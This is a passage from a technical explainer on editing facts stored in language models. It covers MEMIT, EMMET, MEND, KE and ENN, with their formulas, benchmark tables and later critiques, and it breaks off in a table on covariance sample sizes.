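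ROME searches for the output that one MLP layer should produce. MEMIT searches for the hidden state $z_i$ that the model should have at the last of the edited layers, which the paper calls $L$. In GPT-J, that is layer 8. The search again applies to the last token of the subject's name, and gradient descent adjusts a vector $\delta_i$ that the program adds to the existing hidden state:

$$z_i = h_i^{L} + \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log P_{\delta}(o_i \mid x_j + p_i)$$

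Here $o_i$ is the new answer, $p_i$ is the factual prompt and the $x_j$ are random prefixes. The published loss has no equivalent of ROME's penalty for essence drift. To keep the search from moving too far, MEMIT limits the length of $\delta_i$ to three-quarters of the original hidden state's length in GPT-J, and to three-tenths in GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The search takes 25 steps per fact in GPT-J.

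The weights stay fixed during this stage, so the target for one fact doesn't depend on any other. MEMIT can therefore compute all the targets before it changes the first matrix.

### Spreading the change over several layers

A change to the hidden state in layer 3 carries forward to layer 8, along with whatever the later layers add, and MEMIT uses this to divide the work. Meng and colleagues chose the range of layers by causal tracing, taking the layers where freezing the MLP outputs reduced the effect of a restored state the most. They edit these layers in ascending order, and for each layer $l$ the program does the following:

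1. It runs the prompts through the model with all the edits made so far, and reads off the current keys at layer $l$ and the current hidden states at layer $L$.
2. It computes how far each hidden state still is from its target, and divides this gap by the number of layers left to edit:

$$r_i^{l} = \frac{z_i - h_i^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

3. It uses these vectors as the columns of $R$ in the batch formula, and adds the resulting $\Delta$ to the layer's down-projection matrix.

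With six layers, the first is assigned a sixth of the gap, the second a fifth of what remains, and the last the entire remainder. Each layer would contribute a sixth of the total if it closed exactly what it was assigned, but the actual contributions differ, partly because the soft constraint falls short and partly because later layers respond to the changed input. Running the model again after each update allows the next layers to correct for this. If the first layer closes only a twelfth of the gap, for instance, the second is assigned a fifth of the remaining eleven-twelfths, slightly more than its original sixth.

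Meng and colleagues found that editing more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity, and that editing late MLP layers or attention modules worked considerably worse. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested the batch formula on a single layer, without spreading the edits across several layers. The formula handled batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and 256 in Llama 2 7B, so batch editing doesn't depend on spreading. Beyond those sizes, spreading helped in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not in Llama 2.

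The even split is also questionable. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the output of one layer at a time with the value MEMIT would assign to it. The probability of the new answer came close to 1 only when they did this at the last edited layer. At the first, it rose by less than 0.1 in all three models tested. A small effect from one layer is partly by design, since the shares are meant to add up. But a vector that works at layer 8 may not be right for layer 3, even after scaling, and Li and colleagues found that MEMIT's values differ more from directly optimised ones the further a layer is from the last edited layer.

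Li and colleagues then optimised a separate target for each layer. In GPT-J, the first edited layer needed 10.5 optimisation steps on average, the second 1.7 and the third 0.1, and the remaining layers needed none. Their method, BLUE (Boundary Layer UpdatE), therefore edits only the first and last layers of the range, with a separate target for each. It helped most on Llama 3 8B. With 2,000 CounterFact edits applied in batches of 100, BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy from 65.7% to 99.6% and its specificity from 51.6% to 83.8%. On GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was already 98.6%, and the main gain was in specificity, from 63.6% to 74.6%.

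### How low is the rank?

Each $\Delta$ is the product of $R$, which has one column per fact, and a matrix with one row per fact. Its rank can't exceed the number of facts in the batch or the number of rows in the down-projection matrix, which is the width of the hidden state (1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J). Ten facts give an update of rank 10 at most, so its factors take up little space. A batch of 10,000 facts can give GPT-J a full-rank update, and storing its factors takes more space than storing the full matrix.

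The structure of a small update can also reveal what someone edited. In ROME, every row of the update is a multiple of $k^\top C^{-1}$. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that scores candidate keys by how well they fit the rows of an update. It treats ROME as the one-fact case, where the score reduces to the cosine similarity between the candidate key and the edited one.

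### EMMET, an exact batch editor

Gupta and colleagues asked whether a batch editor could keep ROME's exact constraint. They showed that ROME and MEMIT both try to preserve the outputs for old keys while storing new pairs, and differ only in whether they store the new pairs exactly or approximately. Their own method, EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing in a Transformer), minimises the disturbance to old outputs on the condition that $W'k_i = v_i$ for every fact in the batch. It needs one vector of Lagrange multipliers per fact where ROME needs one in total, and the solution is

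$$\Delta = R\,(K^\top C_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top C_0^{-1}$$

For one fact, this is exactly ROME. For a batch, it is the second form of MEMIT's update without the identity matrix.

On CounterFact and zsRE, EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically for batches of up to 10,000 facts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that exactness brings little benefit because the key is itself only an average over random prefixes. There is a simpler explanation in their own method. The matrix $K^\top C_0^{-1}K$ has an inverse only if no key in the batch is a combination of the others, and in practice it was so close to having none that numerical errors became large. To stabilise it, they added a small multiple of the identity, $\alpha I$ with $\alpha = 0.1$. But

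$$\alpha I + K^\top C_0^{-1}K = \alpha\,\big(I + K^\top(\alpha C_0)^{-1}K\big)$$

so the stabilised update is MEMIT's update with $\alpha C_0$ in place of $C_0$. The version of EMMET that they tested is therefore MEMIT with a $\lambda$ one-tenth as large. This fits another of their results: both methods reached the same peak score, but EMMET needed a larger $\lambda$ to get there.

Their comparison of single edits is a better test of exact against approximate storage, because it used a version of ROME with no such term. On 1,000 CounterFact facts, with both methods restricted to one layer, ROME and MEMIT had the same overall score on GPT-J (92.3). ROME was ahead by less than 0.1 on GPT-2 XL and by 0.8 on Llama 2. The extra 1 in MEMIT's denominator therefore lowers its overall score very little on single edits.

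### Ten thousand edits

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT by inserting 10,000 facts and then checking all of them. They compared it with three other methods on GPT-J. ROME made its edits one after another. MEND added up the gradients from all the examples and passed them through its hypernetwork together. Fine-tuning changed one layer, with weight decay to limit the size of the change. On zsRE, under the stricter scoring rule, the results were as follows:

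| Editor | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 42.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 50.7 |

MEMIT's overall score looks mediocre only because the unedited GPT-J answers just 27% of the unrelated questions correctly. Even an editor with perfect efficacy and generalisation would score 52.6 if it left those answers unchanged. ROME destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to answer them. Fine-tuning came second. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because it optimises all the facts together.

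The CounterFact results use the looser rule. A lower fluency score means more repetitive text.

| Model and editor | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | Harmonic mean | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 |
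| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, none | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 | 620.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 | 606.4 |

Under this rule, a model with no information about either answer would score about 50%, so ROME's scores of 50% are no better than chance. The ROME-edited model's text also had almost nothing in common with reference texts about the new facts. Fine-tuning has a respectable overall score, but its fluency score shows that the model could no longer write normal text. MEND left GPT-J nearly unchanged, which explains its high specificity. Of the four methods, only MEMIT stored the facts and left a working model, although it lowered specificity by about 10 points compared with the unedited model.

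The other editors began to fail long before 10,000 edits. On CounterFact, ROME worked well up to 10 edits and was declining by 32. MEND was declining by 6 and had lost all efficacy before 1,000. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific.

The comparison favours MEMIT in two respects. ROME had to make its edits in sequence, each on top of the damage from earlier ones, while MEMIT inserted all the facts at once. MEND used a hypernetwork from the ROME experiments, which made one edit at a time. The comparison does not show how MEMIT performs when it has to apply one batch after another. MEMIT was slower than MEND, however, taking several hours rather than under two minutes.

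Some kinds of fact were harder to edit than others. Meng and colleagues made 300 edits for each of 27 relations from CounterFact. MEMIT beat fine-tuning and MEND on all of them, but every editor had difficulty changing which sport an athlete plays. Mixing two relations in one batch of up to 700 facts neither helped nor hurt, as the results were close to the average of the two edited separately.

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" also tests MEMIT on two sets of true facts. After MEMIT inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections, GPT-J gave the new answer for every edited prompt and for 94% of rephrasings. Inserting 289 pairs of stars and constellations raised its accuracy on them from 53% to 86%.

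### Several facts about one subject

Meng and colleagues remove contradictory edits, such as two different sports for Michael Jordan, before they run a batch. But they allow a new sport and a new birthplace for the same person, and these edits also conflict. The key depends on the subject and the text before it, not on the relation that follows, so the two edits require the matrix to return different values for the same key.

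The batch formula shows what happens. Suppose that $n$ facts share the key $k$, and let $\bar r$ be the average of their residuals. Then

$$\Delta k = \frac{nq}{1 + nq}\,\bar r$$

When $n$ edits share the same key, MEMIT writes the average of their targets. If the targets point in unrelated directions, each answer gets only about $1/n$ of the change it needs. EMMET's exact constraint has no solution in this case, because one matrix can't return two different values for the same key.

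Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) measured the effect in *MEMIT-Merge*. They collected 100 facts about people from Wikidata, each with a different relation, and made two versions of the set. In one, every fact was about John Smith, as in "John Smith's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama". In the other, each fact was about a different person. When the subjects were different, MEMIT's success rate stayed close to 100% as the batch grew. When every subject was John Smith, it dropped sharply with just two facts and was below 50% with ten. Fine-tuning showed no comparable drop.

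Another test supports the shared key as the cause. Dong and colleagues reworded the prompts to put the relation before the name, as in "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith is". The keys then differed somewhat, and MEMIT's success rate fell less.

Their repair, MEMIT-Merge, groups the facts by subject and searches for one value per group, which has to make all of that subject's new answers probable:

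$$v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{j} -\log P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is the relation in the $j$th fact about subject $s$, not a residual. One value can serve several facts because it represents the subject as a whole, and later layers extract the property relevant to the prompt. The search is for a single vector that works for every fact in the group, whereas MEMIT averages vectors that each work for one fact.

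At batch sizes where MEMIT's success rate was around 50%, MEMIT-Merge stayed above 90%. When all 100 facts were about John Smith, MEMIT-Merge reached between 51% and 71% on four models, compared with 27% to 38% for MEMIT. Many of the facts were still not learned, and there may be a limit to how many new facts one vector can store. When every subject was different, the two methods performed about equally well.

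The 10,000-edit results are weak evidence of how well these methods handle edits that share a subject. CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, according to Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*. They built a dataset with 4.9 records per subject and found that ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET all did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The problem also occurred in sequential editing, where the last edit damaged the first if both concerned the same subject. MEND and fine-tuning were much less sensitive to shared subjects, but they were less effective editors to begin with.

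Even a single edit can affect a subject's other properties. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited facts with MEMIT in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, then asked about a different relation of the same subject. In 70% to 75% of cases, the model rated the inserted answer as more probable than the correct one, as if "baseball" were a more likely birthplace for Michael Jordan than Brooklyn. When they asked about the same relation for a different subject, this happened in only 18% to 21% of cases. CounterFact's specificity score misses most of this damage because its neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject.

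## How does MEND turn a gradient into an edit?

MEND uses a small network to turn the gradient for a single correction into a weight change that makes the edit in one step. Mitchell and colleagues train this network in advance on tens of thousands of example edits. ROME and MEMIT instead run a new search for every fact.

The fine-tuning gradient is a sensible starting point because it shows which weight changes would make the new answer more probable. For one token, the gradient is $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the vector that enters the matrix and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A fine-tuning step therefore shifts the output for every input that has a nonzero dot product with $u$, including inputs unrelated to the edited fact. MEND replaces both vectors. Ideally, the replacement for $u$ matches rephrasings of the edited question and little else,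 and the replacement for $\delta$ moves the output in a more useful direction.

### Why the whole gradient is too large an input

The gradient of a $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries. The simplest possible editor would be a linear map with no hidden layer, whose output is just two vectors of length $d$ that multiply to give a rank-one update. Each of its $2d$ outputs needs one weight for each of the $d^2$ inputs, which makes

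$$d^2 \times 2d = 2d^3$$

weights. For $d = 10^4$, about the width of the largest models that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, that is $2 \times 10^{12}$, or some 180 times as many weights as the 11-billion-parameter model they edited. Restricting the map to rank $r$ reduces the count to $r(d^2 + 2d)$, but this is still about 100 million weights for each unit of rank.

### The gradient for one token has rank one

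The product $\delta u^\top$ describes the same gradient with far fewer numbers. To prove this, write $z = Wu$ for the output, so that $\delta_i = \partial L/\partial z_i$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

The output $z_k = \sum_j W_{kj}u_j$ depends only on row $k$ of the matrix. Every term with $k \neq i$ is therefore zero, and in the remaining term $\partial z_i/\partial W_{ij} = u_j$. This leaves

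$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j$$

which is the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $\delta u^\top$. With $\delta = (3, -1)$ and $u = (1, 2, 0)$, for example, the gradient has rows $(3, 6, 0)$ and $(-1, -2, 0)$, both multiples of $u$.

The pair $(u, \delta)$ contains all the information in the gradient, but for GPT-J's down-projection matrix it consists of 20,480 numbers instead of 67 million. Backpropagation already computes both vectors, so obtaining them requires no extra computation. Newer hypernetwork editors still rely on this factorisation. *HiEdit* (2026), for example, uses it to replace a map between $d^2$-sized objects with one between $d$-sized objects.

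MEND transforms each token's pair separately and then adds up the products, so an edit typically has a rank in the tens or as high as 100.

### The editor network

The entries of $u$ and $\delta$ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. MEND therefore rescales each entry to have zero mean and unit variance over the training edits, and joins the two vectors into one long vector $x$. This passes through two similar blocks:

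$$h = s_1 \odot \big(x + \sigma(U_1V_1x + b)\big) + o_1$$

$$g(x) = s_2 \odot \big(h + \sigma(U_2V_2h)\big) + o_2$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each product $UV$ is a low-rank matrix that the program stores as two thin factors. The scales $s$ and offsets $o$ are vectors. The output $g(x)$ has the same length as $x$, and splitting it gives the new pair, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edited matrix is

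$$\tilde W = W - \alpha \sum_t \tilde\delta_t\,\tilde u_t^\top$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens and $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND learns for each matrix.

Each block adds a correction to its input. At the start of training, $U_1$ and $U_2$ contain only zeros, so the corrections are zero and the network returns $x$ unchanged. An untrained MEND therefore takes an ordinary gradient step, apart from the rescaling, and training only has to improve on that step.

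Matrices of the same shape share one editor network, although each matrix has its own scales and offsets. The two matrices of a standard MLP layer differ in shape, so MEND needs only two editor networks however many layers it edits. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) sets the rank of $UV$ to 1,920 in its version of MEND. At that rank, the four thin factors for GPT-J's down-projection matrices still contain about 157 million weights, compared with $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ for the naive linear map.

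Mitchell and colleagues edit the MLP matrices in the last three blocks of GPT-style models. In T5 and BART, they edit the last two blocks of both the encoder, which reads the input, and the decoder, which writes the answer. ROME and MEMIT change much earlier layers. Editing attention matrices in the same blocks as MEND instead worked less well in all four large models they tried. In GPT-J, edit success fell from 0.88 to 0.54.

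### The training loop

Each training record contains an edit, such as the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the answer "Boris Johnson". It also has a rephrasing of the question and an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program runs the edit through the original model and collects $u$ and $\delta$ for every token and every editable matrix.
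2. The editor networks turn these pairs into a temporary set of edited weights $\tilde W$.
3. The edited model answers the rephrased question $x'$, which gives the edit loss $L_e = -\log p_{\tilde W}(y' \mid x')$.
4. The original and edited models both process the unrelated input $x_{loc}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is the locality loss $L_{loc}$.
5. Backpropagation computes the gradient of $0.1\,L_e + L_{loc}$ with respect to the editor's weights, and the optimiser adjusts them.

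The language model's own weights never change during training. The edit loss uses a rephrasing of the question instead of the original, so an editor that only memorised the original wording would score badly.

The training edits don't have to be true. One zsRE record changes the birthplace of the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin from Berkeley to Addis Ababa, because the aim is to learn how to change birthplaces in general. For GPT-style models, each edit makes the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten tokens that a smaller model generated, rather than changing a discrete fact. The "rephrasing" is the same passage with its beginning cut off.

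Training MEND doesn't require second derivatives, even though it involves a gradient inside another gradient. The inputs $u$ and $\delta$ depend only on the frozen language model, so they are fixed, and the outer gradient doesn't have to pass through the calculation that produced them.

### How KE and ENN differ

ENN (Editable Neural Networks) does need second derivatives. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, retrain the base model itself, so that a few steps of ordinary gradient descent will later be enough to correct a mistake without much damage elsewhere. Their training loss adds an edit loss and a locality loss to the model's usual one. With a single editing step and learning rate $\eta$, the edited weights are $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla \ell(\theta)$, and their derivative with respect to the weights in training is

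$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \theta} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 \ell(\theta)$$

which contains the second derivatives of the loss $\ell$. ENN also keeps a copy of the original model for comparison, so its training takes far more memory than MEND's.

After retraining with ENN, an edit to a small image classifier changed its test error by 0.86 percentage points on average instead of 1.77, and the error before any edit stayed at 6.3%. But retraining slightly changes the model even before the first edit, and when Sinitsin and colleagues gave the locality loss ten times more weight, the error before any edit rose to 7.2%.

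KE leaves the base model alone, like MEND, but starts from the text of the edit. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, feed the question, the old answer and the new answer into a recurrent network. For each weight matrix, this network produces a rank-one mask $pq^\top$, a rank-one offset $B$ and a scalar $\gamma$:

$$\Delta W = \gamma\,\big(pq^\top \odot \nabla_W L + B\big)$$

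The factorised gradient shows how limited the mask is. For one token,

$$pq^\top \odot \delta u^\top = (p \odot \delta)(q \odot u)^\top$$

so the mask can only make individual entries of $u$ and $\delta$ larger or smaller, and it applies the same factors to every token. MEND's network can combine entries, and it treats each token differently. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the rank-one restriction is why KE fails on ten-token continuations, which contain more information than a one-word answer. They also point out that KE has to learn to translate from text into weight changes, a step that MEND avoids.

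KE's training differs too. De Cao and colleagues set an upper limit on how far predictions for other inputs may move, rather than adding a locality loss with a fixed weight. They lower the limit by a fifth whenever more than 90% of edits succeed.

### Results on models from 2.7 to 11 billion parameters

Mitchell and colleagues tested single edits on four large models. The GPT models had to produce ten-token continuations, and the T5 models had to answer zsRE questions. The table shows edit success, measured across the edited prompt and its rephrasings. For the GPT models, the figure after the slash is the rise in perplexity on unrelated text, where a smaller rise means less damage.

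| Editor | GPT-Neo (2.7B) | GPT-J (6B) | T5-XL (2.8B) | T5-XXL (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 / 0.195 | 0.80 / 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with a locality loss | 0.40 / 0.026 | 0.36 / 0.109 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KE | 0.00 / 0.137 | 0.01 / 0.068 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 / 0.057 | 0.88 / 0.031 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

MEND had the highest edit success on every model. Its lead was large on GPT-Neo and T5-XL. On T5-XXL it beat plain fine-tuning by only two points, but fine-tuning used up to 100 steps per edit and MEND used one. None of the editors reduced the T5 models' accuracy on other questions by more than about 0.001. This may understate the harm from editing, because the T5 models perhaps hadn't finished learning to answer questions, in which case an edit could also give the model a little extra training.

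In the ROME experiments, KE reached 92.4% efficacy on GPT-2 XL after training on zsRE. Its apparent total failure here may therefore be due to the set-up as well as the size of the models. ENN needed too much memory to run on any of the four models.

MEND's advantage mostly disappears on small models. All three learned editors had an edit success of at least 0.95 on BERT-base (110 million parameters, fact-checking) and BART-base (139 million, zsRE). On the continuation task with distilGPT-2 (82 million), ENN did better than MEND, with an edit success of 0.93 against 0.86 and less than half the damage.

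The question-answering scores are also a poor measure of how hard the task is. Mitchell and colleagues tested a simple cache that stores the model's final hidden state for each edited question and returns the stored answer when a new question's hidden state is close enough. It scored above 0.99 on zsRE with BART-base, slightly better than MEND. On a harder version of the dataset, MEND scored 0.66 and the cache 0.32, and the cache failed completely on free text.

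### Which parts of the design matter

Mitchell and colleagues removed or simplified one part of MEND at a time:

| Variant | Edit success, distilGPT-2 | Perplexity rise, distilGPT-2 | Edit success, BART-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MEND | 0.86 | 0.225 | >0.99 |
| No sharing between matrices | 0.86 | 0.195 | >0.99 |
| No normalisation | 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.97 |
| Random start instead of identity | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.94 |
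| Changes only $u$ | 0.63 | 0.559 | 0.98 |
| Changes only $\delta$ | 0.80 | 0.445 | 0.99 |
| Changes only the shorter of the two | 0.80 | 0.593 | 0.98 |

Normalisation and the identity start are essential for free text. Without either one, training also took about ten times longer. Sharing costs almost nothing.

The last variant matters for scaling because its editor is smaller. In a model with 100 billion parameters or more, $u$ and $\delta$ together can have close to $10^5$ entries, but the shorter of the two has only about $10^4$. Mitchell and colleagues take the variant's edit success of 0.80 as a sign that MEND could work at that size. But the variant did more than twice as much damage to unrelated text as full MEND.

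### What an edit carries over to

MEND's typical mistakes follow from its training data. After Mitchell and colleagues corrected a 770-million-parameter T5 model to answer that Opel makes the Astra, it still matched the Mustang with Ford and the Model S with Tesla, but it now also named Opel as the maker of the F-150 and the Golf. After an edit about who recorded *Thriller*, it credited AC/DC's *Back in Black* to Michael Jackson. The locality loss rarely penalises such errors because it uses random questions, which are seldom about related subjects, such as another car. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test for these errors, which helps explain why MEND's specificity on GPT-2 XL was only 37.9% there.

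The edit loss has a similar limitation, since it rewards only correct answers to rephrasings. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model could reason from an edit. For instance, after learning that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister, it should be able to give the prime minister's year of birth. When the answer didn't appear in the edited text, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters got 9.2% of such questions right before editing and 8.2% after editing with MEND.

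Liu and colleagues then replaced the rephrasings in the edit loss with questions of this kind, and computed the initial gradient from plain sentences instead of question-answer pairs. Accuracy rose to 19.3% with the same training edits and layers as MEND, and to 22.4% with different layers. A hypernetwork can therefore learn more than paraphrasing if its training loss requires it. But putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. On another dataset built by Liu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 64.0% for familiar kinds of questions to 17.7% when both the entities and the relations were new to the hypernetwork.

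### Several edits at once

To make several edits at once, MEND computes an update for each one from the original weights and adds the updates together. Mitchell and colleagues trained a separate editor for each number of edits. In Mitchell's published code, a five-edit experiment uses batches of six examples, five for the edits and one to measure how much they change the model's output on an unrelated input.

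The following results are for zsRE on BART-base. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own version of MEND, which gives the locality loss one-tenth as much weight relative to the edit loss. The "accuracy lost" columns refer to unrelated questions.

| Edits | ENN | MEND | Accuracy lost | Tan and colleagues' MEND | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.002 | – | – |
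| 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.98 | 0.015 |
| 75 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.89 | 0.026 |
| 125 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.91 | 0.040 |

The MEND paper's text gives 96% for 25 edits, but its table gives 0.89, which Tan and colleagues also quote. Part of MEND's decline came from tuning. With less emphasis on locality, 125 edits succeeded 91% of the time, but the harm to other answers more than tripled.

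The rest of the problem comes from adding the updates. Write edit $i$'s update as $a_ib_i^\top$. For the input $u_j$ that belongs to edit $j$, the summed update changes the output by

$$\sum_i a_i\,(b_i^\top u_j) = a_j\,(b_j^\top u_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(b_i^\top u_j)$$

The term outside the sum on the right is the intended effect of edit $j$. The terms inside the sum are interference, and they all vanish only if every other $b_i$ is perpendicular to $u_j$.

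For example, suppose that the output is a single number. One edit should raise it by 1 for the input $(1, 0)$, and another should lower it by 1 for the input $(0.6, 0.8)$. The updates $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$ each work perfectly alone, but their sum, $(0.4, -0.8)$, raises the first output and lowers the second by only 0.4 each. The update $(1, -2)$ would satisfy both edits exactly. Finding it requires using the two inputs together, as MEMIT's least-squares formula does. MEND's network processes one pair at a time. Training on batches can make its vectors overlap less in general, but the network can't adjust one edit to the specific other edits in the batch.

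Tan and colleagues tested this explanation with MALMEN, an editor that uses MEND's hypernetwork design but combines the updates by least squares. For 512 zsRE edits on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, MALMEN's efficacy was 99.7%. It fell to 52.2% when they added the updates instead.

Making the edits perpendicular in a different sense would only partly help. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), a study of locate-then-edit methods, measures the interaction between two updates by multiplying their matrices entry by entry and summing the products. For rank-one updates, this equals $(a_1^\top a_2)(b_1^\top b_2)$, so it is zero whenever the output directions $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular. The edits then can't cancel each other as in the example above. But if $b_1$ overlaps with the second edit's input, the first edit still pushes the second edit's output sideways, away from its target.

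Batch size in training also matters. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) trained MEND on one or ten edits at a time and then tested it on larger batches. At 75 edits, the damage to unrelated answers exceeded the edit success. The editor in the table, which had trained on batches of 75, did far better.

### Scores in later benchmarks

Results from more recent evaluations of MEND vary widely. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports that MEND's single edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded 97.7% of the time on both zsRE and CounterFact. The edits carried over to 95.4% of rephrasings on zsRE but only 43.3% on CounterFact. MEND's locality score on CounterFact was 83.4%, more than twice the specificity reported in the ROME paper, though the two scores probably don't measure the same thing.

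The scoring method alone can change how well an editor appears to work. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that most evaluations use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct preceding tokens of the answer at each step, even if the model would have written something else. These evaluations also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues instead let the edited model write freely and had another language model judge the answer. On zsRE, MEND's success on Llama 2 7B fell from 96.7% to 28.8%, while ROME's fell from 96.4% to 74.1%. On Mistral 7B, however, MEND's success fell only to 71.9%, which was better than ROME's.

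A software fault could explain such a large gap between two models of similar size. Yang and colleagues ran every method through EasyEdit, a library that reimplements many editors. Ripa and Davies (2026) used the same library for *CounterMoral*, a benchmark for editing moral judgments, and dropped MEND after unexpectedly poor results, which they attributed to a likely implementation error. They did not identify the error, so it is unclear whether it affected anyone else's scores. The results on GPT-Neo, GPT-J and T5 don't depend on EasyEdit, because Mitchell and colleagues used their own code.

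## What must be computed before the first edit?

Before the first edit, ROME and MEMIT need a key covariance matrix for every layer they edit, and MEND needs a trained hypernetwork. Computing either can take longer than thousands of edits. Published timings usually exclude this preparation, starting when the program receives a fact and stopping when it returns the changed weights. Timed this way, ten edits to GPT-J took MEND half a second and ROME about two and a half minutes in tests by Yao and colleagues.

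### Collecting the key covariance matrix

To estimate the matrix $C$, a program runs Wikipedia text through the model, reads off the key at every token in the layer, and averages the products:

$$C \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_ik_i^\top$$

This takes only forward passes and needs no examples of edits. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used 100,000 samples of text. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put the number of keys at about 44 million per layer, which works out at 440 tokens per sample. They measured these times on one A6000, a graphics card with 48 GB of memory:

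| Model | Hours per layer | Hours for all edited layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1.5 | – |
| GPT-J (6B) | 6 | 36 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8 | 40 |

The precomputation takes roughly an hour per layer for every billion parameters. ROME edits a single layer, so it would need about 6 hours on GPT-J, while MEMIT needs 36.

MEMIT's 36 hours is exactly six times the figure for one layer, so the program seems to run the text through the model again for each layer. One forward pass produces the keys for all six layers, so filling all six matrices together would probably save most of that time, even with the full sample. The program would then have to hold six matrices of 268 million entries each in memory.

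For GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues halved the sample to 50,000 texts and ran the model at 16-bit precision, but many researchers have kept the original sample size. *AnyEdit++* (2026) still uses 100,000 samples and calls this the standard MEMIT setting. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló et al., 2026) reports that processing a sample of this size takes roughly 56 hours for Llama 3 8B on a single A100, and proposes an editor that skips the step. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) replaces the covariance matrix with an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, computed once from only 1,000 examples.

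The layers to edit also have to be chosen once per model. Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts in GPT-J, using ten noise samples per fact. For an eight-token prompt, restoring each token at each of the 28 layers takes 224 runs per noise sample, so tracing 501 prompts of that length would take about 1.1 million short runs. Anyone editing a well-studied model can reuse the published layers, but a new model needs its own tracing or a sweep over layers.

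### How few keys are enough?

Gupta and colleagues asked how much of the 44 million-key sample the editors need. The formulas set a minimum because they contain a matrix inverse. Each product $kk^\top$ has rank one, and $C$ has $d_k$ rows, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. A sum of fewer than $d_k$ products therefore can't be invertible.

ROME inverts $C$, so at least $d_k$ independent keys must come from the text. MEMIT inverts $C_0 + KK^\top$, which also includes the keys of the new facts, so for a single edit at least $d_k - 1$ must come from the text. The key length $d_k$ is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, 16,384 in GPT-J and 11,008 in Llama 2 7B, so even the largest minimum is less than 0.04% of 44 million.

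The minimum turned out to be too small in practice. Gupta and colleagues tried samples of one to ten times the key length. The table gives MEMIT's overall score for batches of 256 CounterFact edits:

| Number of keys | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_k$ | 68.0 | 63.2 | 63.0 |
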